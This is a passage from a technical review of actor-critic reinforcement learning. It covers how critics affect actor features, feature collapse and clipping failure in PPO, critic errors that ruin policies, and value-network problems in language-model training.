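| I(Z;Z′) | The features show whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic learned more about the level and about how the game unfolds. The actor kept somewhat less information about the level and more about actions, and it lost nearly all information about whether two screens are consecutive. Garcin and colleagues found the same general pattern in PPG and a close variant. PPO with separate networks outscored a shared network four times its size, so the gains in performance did not come from more parameters.

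The first measure matters because of a theorem that limits how much worse an agent can do on new levels than on its training levels:

gap ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) · I(Z;L) )

Here |L| is the number of training levels, Z is the actor's features, and D is a constant chosen so that no value exceeds D/2 in absolute value. If values lie between 0 and 10, D can be 20. With 200 training levels and features that carry one unit of information about the level, the gap is at most √(800/200) = 2 points. Cutting that information by 20% lowers the limit to about 1.8. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so an actor whose features identify every level might still generalise well.

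Garcin and colleagues' inspection task shows why one trunk may not suit both the actor and the value network. Parts arrive on an assembly line, and the agent earns a reward for each one it correctly accepts or rejects. Accepting a faulty part ends the episode. Suppose each correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. With three parts left, the value under the best policy is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, whether the current part is sound or faulty. A perfect value network therefore has to encode how many parts remain, but it does not have to encode whether the current part is faulty, which is the only information the actor needs.

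If a trunk kept only the information this critic needed, the actor's best policy would be to reject everything, because that at least keeps the episode going. Real trunks also train on the policy loss and can hold more than one kind of information, so they are unlikely to fail this completely. But the example shows how even an error-free critic could displace features the actor needs.

### Value information that carries over to new levels

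Some value information is useful to an actor. A screen that shows the goal close by has a high value in any level, whereas a black background has a high value only if the black level happens to be short. Garcin and colleagues separate the two kinds with an identity:

I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + [I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|V)]

The first term is the information about value that the features carry even when the level is known. The part in brackets is specific to individual levels, and increasing it also increases I(Z;L), the quantity in the theorem.

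This could explain why PPG generalises well even though it trains the actor's network to predict values. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the auxiliary phase uses far more data than a policy phase update, by a factor equal to the number of rounds between auxiliary phases. Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data and found that the actor's value information and score rose only when the auxiliary phase used large and varied batches. The increase in level information came mainly from the extra gradient updates.

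*PPG Reloaded* (Wang et al., 2023) reached a similar conclusion from tests on all 16 Procgen games. Cobbe and colleagues had found that PPG did worse when auxiliary phases were too frequent, and suggested that each phase interferes with the policy. But when phases are more frequent, each one also has less stored data. According to *PPG Reloaded*, the important factors are the variety of the data and the strength of the penalty on policy changes, not how rarely the auxiliary phase happens.

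Published results still conflict on whether separating PPO's actor and critic networks helps. Garcin and colleagues found that separating them was enough to improve scores on both training levels and new ones, even though the actor then gets no training on values. Cobbe and colleagues found that the same change badly hurt training on the same set of games. Differences in tuning or network design may be responsible. Until someone reproduces both results in one codebase, it isn't safe to say that actors need value gradients to learn from images.

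### How a separate critic still affects the actor

Garcin and colleagues measured 37% more value information in the separate actor than in the shared trunk, even though the separate actor was not trained on a value loss. To check whether this came from the data that the policy collected, they divided the value information in the features by that in the observations, I(Z;V)/I(O;V). If separation raised the information in the observations from 2 units to 2.74 and in the features from 1 unit to 1.37, the features would hold 37% more information but the ratio would stay at 0.5.

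The ratio did not change significantly, while the value information in the observations rose. The critic had apparently steered the policy towards parts of the game where values were easier to predict. This steering could also hurt performance. When Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an extra loss that spreads out the features of states with different values, the agent's observations contained more value information, but the agent generally performed worse. Some such losses improved the critic's predictions but kept the agent from reaching the best policy.

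*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes another way a separate critic can affect the actor, which occurs when the critic has too little information about the level. A critic that can't distinguish the two Ninja levels predicts about 7.0 for both. An agent that finishes each level in the usual time then gets an advantage of +0.9 at the start of the short level and −0.9 at the start of the long one. These offsets are more than ten times the value lost by standing still for a step, and they can reinforce a poor action in the short level and discourage a good one in the long level.

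The offsets depend only on the level and state, so they leave the expected update unchanged, as in the corridor example. But an agent learns from individual samples, and each update affects which actions it tries next. In a simple model with a few actions, Liu and colleagues prove that the policy reaches the same optimum with or without the offsets, but with the offsets it repeatedly moves away from the optimum before reaching it.

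Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give the critic the level's identity but withhold it from the actor. On Procgen, a critic with a separate output for each training level raised average scores on new levels by 40.8%. In a walking task on varied terrain, the same change raised the average return on new terrain from 90.7 to as much as 190.4. When the actor also received the terrain's identity, its performance collapsed, even on the training terrain. The study measured returns, not features, but the result is consistent with Raileanu and Fergus's argument that a critic benefits from details of individual levels that an actor should ignore.

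### When critic gradients help the actor

All of these comparisons use critics that predict V(s), the value of a state. A Q-function has to value each action separately, so the features it requires are more like the actor's. With three parts left on the assembly line, accepting a sound part is worth 2.71 points and accepting a faulty one is worth nothing. A Q-function can predict both values correctly only if its features distinguish sound parts from faulty ones. In principle, an actor could then choose correctly using the critic's features alone.

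In *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control*, Yang and Nguyen (2021) built a version of SAC in which the actor and two Q-functions share a recurrent trunk, which summarises everything the agent has seen so far. Only the Q-functions' losses train the trunk. The shared trunk performed about as well as separate trunks, though it was less stable on one task and reached better final performance on another.

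SAC normally limits overestimation by using the lower of two predicted values, which works best when the two Q-functions make different mistakes. With the shared trunk, their predictions became higher and more alike. Yang and Nguyen warn that this could lead to overestimation, although it did not visibly hurt performance in their tests.

Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, did the reverse using TD3, which also learns Q-functions. They blocked the critic's gradient so that only the actor trained a shared transformer, and this worked about as well as separate transformers. When both losses trained the shared transformer, performance collapsed, and on one simulated robot the gradients became extremely large. A trunk can therefore learn useful features from either loss alone, at least in these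 robot-control tasks. The collapse seems to come from combining the two losses, so a shared trunk's failure doesn't show that the critic's features were bad.

Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* that Q-functions can also learn shortcuts. They pretrained a vision network on recordings of robot arms successfully completing tasks, then used it as the starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. In successful recordings, the arm's position shows how close the task is to completion, so a critic can predict values well without using information about the object the robot has to handle.

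Hung and colleagues measured this shortcut by swapping either the arm's position or the image features between two recorded moments and checking how far the predicted value moved towards that of the other moment. The predictions of a SAC critic trained only on value prediction depended almost entirely on the arm position (a score of 0.90) and hardly at all on the image (0.09). As in Ninja, the critic can fit its targets even when the features lack information the actor needs.

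Their method, value representation pretraining (VRP), adds a loss that trains the critic to rate successful actions above other possible actions in the same state. Telling these actions apart usually requires seeing the object. The VRP critic relied more on the image (0.53) than on the arm position (0.35). In a task where the arm had to pick up an object, a linear model predicted the object's angle relative to the gripper better from VRP's features (R² = 0.81) than from those of a network trained to imitate the recorded actions (R² = 0.50).

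With an algorithm that reuses old data, VRP raised the average success rate over 18 simulated tasks from 81.0% to 91.7% and needed about half as many steps to match a network that started from random weights. With PPO, it raised the success rate on three of the tasks from 86.4% to 96.8%. Pretraining with an ordinary value-based method also raised PPO's success rate, to 95.7%, but it helped the algorithm that reuses old data less, and not on every set of tasks.

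VRP keeps the vision network and the first layer of the critic but discards the layers that turn features into predicted values. Hung and colleagues argue that the old values become wrong as the policy improves, while the features remain useful. In their experiments, starting the new critic's first layer from scratch removed the whole benefit, so some of the useful information was in the critic. This is good evidence that features can remain useful after the value estimates that shaped them become outdated, although those estimates were not faulty from the start.

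Many recent systems avoid the risk by not letting the value loss train the actor's features. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system that uses sound and depth sensing, shares one network between actor and critic but blocks the value gradient. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC's separate networks and advantage head. Blocking the gradient would also stop a faulty critic from damaging the actor's features through the shared trunk, but the critic could still damage them through the advantages or the data. Moalla and colleagues saw features collapse even in actors that shared no weights with a critic.

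Whether critic gradients help an actor seems to depend less on the critic's accuracy than on what it has to learn to make its predictions. They help most when the critic has to compare actions, or when its data are too varied for it to memorise individual levels. They do the most harm when the critic can predict well from details that the actor should ignore, or when both losses update the same layers at once. Wrong targets could make either situation worse, but none of these studies deliberately trained a value head on wrong targets to see how the actor's features would change.

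## Feature collapse when actor and critic share no weights

A critic can affect the features of a separate actor only through the advantages and, as Garcin and colleagues found, through the data that the policy collects. Moalla and colleagues found that a separate actor's features can still collapse, which suggests that the value loss is not the main cause.

### What happened to the actors

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with separate actor and critic networks and five runs per setting. The last hidden layer had 512 units on Atari and 64 on the robots. The Atari networks used ReLU, and the robot networks used tanh in some runs and ReLU in others, for a total of eight robot configurations.

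PPO makes several passes, called epochs, over each batch of data. On Atari, a batch held 1,024 steps in four minibatches, so the standard 4 epochs meant 16 updates before the agent collected new data. Moalla and colleagues also tried 6 and 8 epochs on Atari, and they tried between 10 and 20 on the robots. Extra epochs fit the networks more tightly to data that will soon be out of date, so the researchers could strengthen the effect of changing data while keeping the rewards and the learning rate the same.

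The actor's effective rank declined in five of the six games (all except QBert) and in seven of the eight robot configurations. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the four robots. The deterioration generally began sooner with more epochs, but it also occurred with the standard 4 if training lasted long enough. On the game Phoenix, PPO with its usual settings collapsed in runs of 200 million steps, twice the length of the main experiments.

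On Atari, a collapsed actor gave almost the same probability to every action in every state, because nearly all the units in its last hidden layer were dead. This differs from a more familiar failure, in which a policy becomes too certain of one action and stops exploring.

### How dead units defeat clipping

PPO has a safeguard that ought to prevent such drastic changes. For each recorded action, it compares the current probability with the probability when the agent collected the batch, ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), and maximises

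min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A is the advantage and ε is 0.1 on Atari. Once an action with a positive advantage has become more than 10% likelier than it was, its gradient drops to zero. The same happens when an action with a negative advantage has become more than 10% less likely.

The clipping limit only removes the gradient from the state it applies to, so updates on other states can still change that state's action probabilities. Clipping therefore relies on different states having different enough features that an update on one has little effect on the others.

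In Moalla and colleagues' runs, the features lost this property gradually. The inputs to the last hidden layer's units, called pre-activations, kept growing in every game and robot task. Large negative pre-activations can kill ReLU units. Dead units output zero, so the size of the features can look stable even while the pre-activations explode, which makes the growth easy to miss.

Moalla and colleagues use a toy setting to show what happens to clipping when only one unit is left alive. Each state then has a single number as its feature. Suppose state x has the feature 1 and state y has the feature 3, and there are two actions with output weights θ₁ and θ₂. The probability of the first action in state s is

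π(a₁|s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂)·φ(s)))

Both weights start at zero, so both actions have a probability of 0.5 everywhere. The first action has an advantage of 1 in both states, and clipping should stop its probability from rising much above 0.55. With a learning rate of 0.15, the probabilities change like this:

| | First action in x | First action in y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one update on x | 0.54 | 0.61 |
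| After two updates on x | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The probability in y has risen by 42%, about four times the intended limit, without any updates on y. Updates on y in between would have had no effect, because y was already past its limit after the first step, and clipping then sets the gradient to zero rather than pulling the probability back. If the features of x and y had been (1, 0) and (0, 3), the updates on x would have left the probability in y at 0.50.

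With tanh units, the features of x and y can also have opposite signs. Each update that makes the first action more likely in x then makes it less likely in y, even though its advantage is positive in both states. In Moalla and colleagues' simulation of this case, the updates from one state dominate and push the action's probability in the other state below its starting value.

The real runs fit this account only near the end. Around the collapse, some action probabilities fell far below the clipping limit. Moalla and colleagues found no significant correlation between the state of the features and the size of these violations while the features were still rich. On Atari, the correlation appeared once the rank had dropped to single digits and nearly all of the 512 units had died. Broken clipping can therefore explain why the final collapse is so abrupt, but not why the features deteriorated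 for millions of steps before it.

It also doesn't explain why the agents failed to recover. Moalla and colleagues attribute this failure to capacity loss, which rose sharply in the actor around the collapse. Each new batch improved PPO's objective less than the one before, until training hardly changed the actor.

### Which network failed first

On Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed. This suggests that a failing critic didn't cause the collapse, since the critic would then be expected to show damage first. In most of the other environments, the critic's rank fell only after the policy's performance had declined. A failing policy earns fewer rewards, which gives the critic less to represent, so the damage may have spread from the actor to the critic.

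The critics on Phoenix also lost capacity, but those whose actors survived ended up losing more than those whose actors collapsed, which doesn't fit the idea of a failing critic either. The critics of surviving actors probably lost more because the policy kept improving and giving them new values to learn.

In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's rank instead collapsed before the actor's. This fits Lyle and colleagues' finding that value networks lose rank when nearly all their targets are zero. The order doesn't establish that the critic damaged the actor, since rare rewards also leave the actor with little to learn from.

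Moalla and colleagues conclude from the Phoenix runs that the value network did not drive the collapse. The order of events in those runs is good evidence that the critic's features did not collapse first, but much weaker evidence that its values were right. A critic whose features have a high rank can still assign the higher value to the worse of two actions, and the actor would receive that error through the advantages.

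### Changing the features, the trunk and the optimiser

Moalla and colleagues' main remedy is Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO). It extends the idea behind clipping from the action probabilities to the features, by adding a penalty to the actor's loss:

L_PFO = E[ Σₜ ‖z(sₜ) − z_old(sₜ)‖² ]

Here z(s) is the vector of pre-activations in the last hidden layer, and z_old(s) is the same vector for the policy that collected the batch. The penalty applies to pre-activations instead of outputs, so it can still change the weights of dead units. A variant applies the penalty to all the hidden layers.

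With PFO, the pre-activations stayed smaller, fewer units died, the rank was higher, the actor lost less capacity, and the violations of the clipping limit shrank. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, another Atari game, performance no longer collapsed in any of the runs. PFO leaves the critic's loss and the way PPO computes advantages unchanged, so preventing the collapse did not require a better critic. Wrong advantages from the critic could still have contributed to the collapse, because PFO limits changes in the features whatever causes them.

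Sharing a trunk between the actor and critic had opposite effects depending on the rewards. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, the value loss kept the actor's rank low but usually stopped it from collapsing. Both the highest and lowest ranks disappeared, and the worst runs scored better. On Gravitar, where rewards are sparse, the shared features and performance both collapsed completely.

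To test whether the rewards were responsible, Moalla and colleagues hid each reward on Phoenix with a probability of 90%. Sharing a trunk then hurt the agent instead of helping it. This is one of the few experiments in this literature that deliberately changes a critic's targets and measures the effect on the actor. But hiding rewards made the targets noisier as well as sparser, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A reward of 1 point becomes 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

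The last group of interventions changed the Adam optimiser, whose running averages of past gradients may be out of date after each new batch. Moalla and colleagues either reset these averages for every batch or made one of them fade faster. Both changes raised the rank on Atari and sometimes improved scores, but neither was enough to prevent collapse, and both did badly on Gravitar.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

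*Mind the Phase* repeated the epoch experiment on a simulated four-legged robot, again with separate actors and critics. Increasing the epochs from 5 to 10 raised the actor's feature rank instead of lowering it. In a plain network, the rank after 1,000 rounds of training rose from 68 to 92, while the reward for a regular gait fell from 8.45 to 7.35. In a network with layer normalisation and skip connections, the rank rose from 97 to 124 and the reward hardly changed.

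Several differences could explain the conflict with Moalla and colleagues. The plain network used ELU units, which, unlike ReLU units, don't switch off completely. PPO also adjusted its learning rate automatically to limit policy changes, whereas Moalla and colleagues kept theirs constant. Most importantly, *Mind the Phase* measured the rank of the pre-activations. A dead ReLU unit's input can still vary between states, so this measure could stay high after the features had collapsed.

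*Mind the Phase* also tested PFO. PFO raised the feature rank in all ten comparisons and more than doubled it in three. Reward rose in seven comparisons and fell in three, never changing by more than about 5%, and some comparisons used only a single run. The agents were mostly healthy, so PFO had little collapse to prevent. Its benefit on Atari probably came from preventing severe failures rather than from the higher rank itself.

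### Wrong values that ruin a policy

In two studies from 2026, the critic's values favoured behaviour that would not have earned the most reward, and the performance of a previously successful policy collapsed.

In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid for advertising space. Each episode has five auctions, and a rival always bids 5. A higher bid wins, and the agent pays what it bid. The agent doesn't receive the value of the adverts it has won until the episode ends, so winning looks like a pure loss at first. A bid slightly below 5 wins nothing, so the reward drops sharply right next to the most profitable bids.

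The actor-critic agent used fully bootstrapped advantages, r + V(next state) − V(state). At one learning rate, all three runs improved substantially and then dropped to almost zero reward for good. The researchers reran one of them and examined its critic shortly before the collapse, in a state with two auctions left. They calculated the true value of each bid by simulating the rest of the episode 50,000 times under the agent's own policy:

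| | Losing this auction | Winning with a bid just above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 + 10 = 10 | −5 + 20 = 15 |
| Critic's value | 0 + 0 = 0 | −5 + 0 = −5 |

The first number in each sum is the immediate reward and the second is the value of what follows, both rounded. The critic estimated the value of what follows at almost zero, so its totals included the cost of winning but almost none of the benefit. As in the corridor example, this reversed the ranking of the two actions, and the actor learned to bid too low. Once it stopped winning, it collected hardly any data that could correct the critic.

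This kind of failure can happen without critic error. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that has no critic and learns from Monte Carlo returns, also collapsed at some learning rates. A large update can accidentally push the bids to a level where the agent loses every auction. The agent then gets zero reward and no information about how to recover.

After the researchers limited the size of the updates and replaced the ReLU units in the actor's output with smoother ones, REINFORCE no longer collapsed in any run. This was true even when it used a value network as a baseline, subtracting V(state) from the Monte Carlo return. But at the two larger step sizes, five of the six runs with bootstrapped advantages still collapsed. The baseline and bootstrapped versions both had a value network, but errors in that network could change the ranking of the actions only in the bootstrapped version. This is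 reasonable evidence that wrong values caused the remaining collapses, although the researchers inspected the critic at only one checkpoint.

The other study, *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026), simulated a tumour containing drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. A policy chose the daily dose, and a case counted as cured if the tumour stayed below 5% of its maximum size for 200 days in a row. A hand-designed controller always achieved a cure, and an actor trained to imitate it cured all 30 simulated cases.

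The researchers then fine-tuned this actor with SAC. The cure rate fell from 100% to 0% within 1,000 gradient steps at all five strengths of SAC's bonus for varied behaviour, with three runs at each strength. TD3, which has no such bonus, failed in the same way, as did a version of SAC with a penalty for departing from the original policy. The fine-tuned policy gave low doses from the start and kept the tumour stable at a size too large to count as a cure.

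Dimitrov and Spigler found that a collapsed agent's critic rated the collapsed policy's dose above the successful controller's dose in 96% of the states along a successful treatment. They caution that this doesn't prove the critic caused the failure. The rating may not be an error either, because SAC's critic estimates the value of taking an action and then following the current policy. If that policy will undertreat the tumour afterwards, one correct dose may achieve little, and the critic could be right to rate it lower. The auction study avoided this problem by calculating the true values under the agent's own policy. Checking the critic before the collapse would also help, because cloning trained only the actor, and the critic presumably started with random weights.

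Neither study measured features, so neither can show whether wrong values damaged them. The tumour policy could easily have failed with its features intact. Before any fine-tuning, adding a little noise to its observations cut its cure rate from 100% to 5%, so a slight change in the doses may be enough to reduce the cure rate to zero. One could test whether the features survived by freezing the hidden layers of the collapsed actor and retraining its output layer on the controller's doses. In the auction study, the actor had only four units per layer and used ReLU, so dead units plausibly contributed to the failure. The smoother output units helped, but they also changed how far each update moved the bids.

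### Blaming the critic or the changing data

Evidence that changing data can cause feature collapse also comes from outside PPO. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images without a critic. With fixed targets, the effective rank did not collapse and the number of dormant units stayed limited. With changing targets, the rank collapsed and more units became dormant. In Aviral Kumar and colleagues' gridworld, however, correct targets that changed with the policy did not lower the rank, so the effect must depend on how the targets change or on the network.

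Robot policies might also collapse even when the critic is accurate and the data is fresh. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study policies that choose a continuous action by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the network's output. σ shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the typical gradient then grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the loss in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, that is a tenfold and a hundredfold increase, so a learning rate that used to be safe may become far too high. This mechanism can't explain the collapses on Atari, where actions are discrete, and the theorems cover gradients and curvature, not the rank of the features.

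Long training runs can also stall while the features remain healthy. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes work in which PPO stopped improving because its batches gave a poor estimate of the objective. A plateau in the score by itself is therefore not a sign of feature collapse.

The critic could easily have contributed to the actor's feature collapse in Moalla and colleagues' experiments. With λ at 0.95, an advantage uses real rewards from only about 20 steps on average, or about one second of Atari play, before it relies on the critic's prediction. PPO also rescaled the advantages in each minibatch to a standard size, which protects the actor when the critic's values are all inflated by the same factor. But when rewards are rare and the true advantages are close to zero, rescaling magnifies any remaining errors.

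Critic errors can interfere with clipping. Suppose an action has already become 15% more likely and its true advantage is negative, so PPO should make it less likely. If the critic's error makes the estimated advantage positive, clipping sets the gradient to zero and the action stays too likely. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) found this kind of interaction in small experiments, where a measure of the distortion was about five times as large with a slow-learning critic as with a fast one. The actor also affects the critic, because every change in the actor changes the values the critic has to predict. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a similar loop, in which updates to each network unintentionally change its outputs on states outside the batch, and these changes affect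 the other network's training.

Varying the number of epochs doesn't cleanly separate the two causes either. Extra epochs trained both the actor and the critic for longer, which could have made the critic's values better or worse.

Even so, repeated updates on changing data look like the main cause of the collapses on Atari. Extra epochs accelerated them, PFO stopped them without correcting the critic, and similar damage occurs in networks that have no critic. Critic error may have made them worse, but nobody has measured by how much. The auction study supports the claim that wrong values can ruin a policy through the advantages alone, but it doesn't show what happens to the features.

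An Atari emulator would allow a direct test because it can save a game and resume it from the same point. Researchers could play on from each state many times under the current policy, average the returns to get nearly correct advantages, and train the actor on those with 8 epochs per batch. If the actor's rank still collapsed on Phoenix, the critic's errors could not be the cause.

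## Measurements of critics in language-model training

For a language model, the state is the text so far, so researchers can go back to any point in an answer, let the model finish it a hundred times and count how often it succeeds. In 2026, two teams with some members in common used this method to check critics step by step. They found that a critic's scores can separate good answers from bad ones overall and still be no better than chance on individual steps.

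### Where the value network sits

In PPO for language models, the value network is usually a second copy of the model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gave the policy and the value network completely separate parameters, because updates to a shared network's value estimates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Sharing parameters is riskier for a pretrained language model than for an Atari network that starts with random weights, because the language model already has useful features that the updates can damage.

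Using a second copy of the language model as the critic typically doubles the memory that training needs, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Some developers still do this at large scale. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a critic with 122 billion parameters alongside a policy of the same size.

Adding a small value head to the policy itself takes less compute than training a separate critic. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a method for agents that act over many turns, uses such a head. Like *ADAPT*, it blocks the value loss's gradient from reaching the policy's layers, so the head predicts values from features that the value loss can't change.

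### Starting from a reward model

A value network that starts from the reward model's weights inherits the reward model's flaws, but not all of them matter. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A value network is supposed to predict the reward model's scores, so it would have to learn this bias anyway.

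Unfinished answers are a bigger problem, because the reward model has only learned to score complete ones. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a failure of PPO to this problem. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve competition maths problems by reasoning at length. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward did not favour short answers, because it came from a program that checked only the final result.

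The value network gave low scores to the beginnings of answers and higher scores as they became more complete, which gave early tokens larger advantages than late ones. For example, if the predicted value rises by 0.01 with every token and λ is 0.95, the rises add up to an advantage of about 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2 for a token far from the end, but only about 0.05 for a token five tokens from the end, ignoring the final reward. PPO was therefore reinforcing early tokens because of their position, regardless of their content.

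Yuan and colleagues also found a problem with the value network's training targets. With λ at 0.95, the final reward's weight in the target for a token n steps earlier is 0.95ⁿ. This weight is about 0.6% when n is 100 and practically zero when n is 1,000, so the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of the network's own predictions.

VC-PPO first trains the value network on answers from the fixed starting policy, using Monte Carlo returns. During reinforcement learning, it uses a λ of 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the actor's advantages. With a context of 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME, an American maths competition, compared with 35.8% for GRPO and 5.6% for ordinary PPO. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

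VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME, and a version without separate λ settings for the actor and critic scored 29.4%. The second version's AIME scores exactly match those of a run listed elsewhere in the paper with λ = 1 for both networks. If they are the same run, the drop shows that the actor benefits from a lower λ, and it remains untested whether decaying rewards in the critic's targets hurts performance.

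Pretraining the value network stopped the answers from getting shorter. But the pretraining updated every layer, so this result doesn't show whether the problem came from the inherited features or only from the weights that turned them into values.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* gives a separate reason to distrust bootstrapped targets. A common check on a critic is explained variance, the share of the variation in its targets that its predictions account for. With λ at 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, which it can easily match even when they are wrong.

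### The first updates to a critic

The new value head's weights affect how quickly the inherited features change. As in the theory section, the gradient that reaches a token's hidden state h is e·w, the value error times the head's weights. If the head starts with very small weights, even a large error hardly changes the layers below.

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a model with 35 billion parameters. The head had only 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten critic updates. Most training code limits the length of the whole gradient, so a large gradient in the head also shrinks the updates to every other layer. A common limit of 1 shrank 99.7% of updates. A limit of 10 shrank only 12.5%, but the critic's final error was the same. The inherited features may therefore change slowly at first without making the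 final critic less accurate.

The choice of data for pretraining the critic mattered more. Of the starting policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens, only 5.0% were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic pretrained only on the early answers could learn that long answers are nearly always wrong, which stops being true as the policy improves. Shen and colleagues mixed in answers from stronger policies, which made the critic more accurate early on and improved the final policy. The mixed dataset also differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

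*EasyPPO* (2026) finds that training can also become unstable when prompts with very noisy returns dominate the critic's updates. Giving those prompts less weight, together with two other changes to the critic's training, improved the best scores on three tasks by 2% to 15% relative to PPO.

### Flat values within an answer

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a critic's predictions with values estimated from repeated continuations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, so the true value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. They took 64 answers, stopped each at 19 evenly spaced points, and had the policy finish it 128 to 256 times from each point.

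The estimated values often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions hardly changed. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. In an example from *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model solving an equation wrongly wrote that x = 0 was the only solution. Its chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by 4. Over many answers, the critic was no better than chance at predicting the direction of change. It was correct 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

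Li and colleagues' first explanation comes from the critic's loss. With λ = 1 and no discounting, every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. Let v̄ be the average prediction over the answer's T tokens. Each error can be split into two parts:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this and averaging over the tokens leaves a cross term, 2(v̄ − R) times the average of (vₜ − v̄). That average is zero by definition, so

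(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term on the right is the error in the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so any variation adds to the loss.

If a three-token answer is correct (R = 1) and the true values at its tokens were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a critic that predicts those values perfectly has a loss of (0.64 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.31. Of this, 0.25 is the squared error of the average prediction, 0.5, and 0.06 is the variance of the predictions. A critic that predicts 0.5 at every token has a loss of only 0.25.

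In the long run, accurate predictions give a lower loss than flat ones, because the average squared error over all possible answers is lowest when every prediction equals the true value. Suppose success depends on a single step that the model gets right half the time. The true value is 0.5 before the step and either 1 or 0 after it. A perfect critic predicts (0.5, 1) for correct answers and (0.5, 0) for wrong ones, with a loss of (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125 in both cases. A flat critic that always predicts 0.5 avoids the variance penalty, but its loss is 0.25. The penalty can therefore flatten the values only while the critic lacks the data, training or features to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

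### The critic's hidden states

The features could be part of the problem. The critic's predictions at two points in an answer differ by w·(hₜ − hₛ), so if the hidden states hₜ and hₛ are nearly the same, the predicted values are too. Li and colleagues found that the critic's hidden states at nearby tokens were very similar throughout training.

Similar hidden states also make training repetitive. The gradient for the value head at token t is 2(vₜ − R)hₜ, so neighbouring tokens with similar hidden states and errors of the same sign produce almost the same update. Li and colleagues also measured this similarity in the full gradient and found that it declined as tokens got further apart. An answer with thousands of tokens therefore gives the critic much less varied information than its length suggests.

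Some similarity is expected because neighbouring states share nearly all of their text. The pattern resembles the feature co-adaptation that Aviral Kumar and colleagues found in DQN, but bootstrapping can't be the cause here because λ was 1.

Li and colleagues reproduced value flattening in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to a goal while avoiding holes. They could compare the critic's predictions directly with the true value of every square. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. This shows that flattening isn't specific to language models. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the variance penalty, because a larger grid also gives the critic more squares to learn.

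### Training the critic on three tokens

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, applies the value loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, and also at 95% for long answers. The critic still predicts a value for every token, and the targets and the actor's loss stay the same.

SP³O reduced the critic's squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. This error was calculated after subtracting each answer's average, so it reflects only the rises and falls within an answer. During training, ordinary PPO's critic got better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each answer, whereas SP³O improved both.

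The median effective rank of the critic's hidden states also rose, from 4.33 to 5.63. These numbers aren't comparable with the ranks from Atari, because Li and colleagues compute the rank over the tokens of a single answer, after scaling each hidden state to length 1 and subtracting the average. They also use an entropy formula based on squared singular values, which would give 1.7 for the first section's example, with singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1.

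The policies improved as well. The scores below are average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Maths | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | General reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Maths | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | General reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

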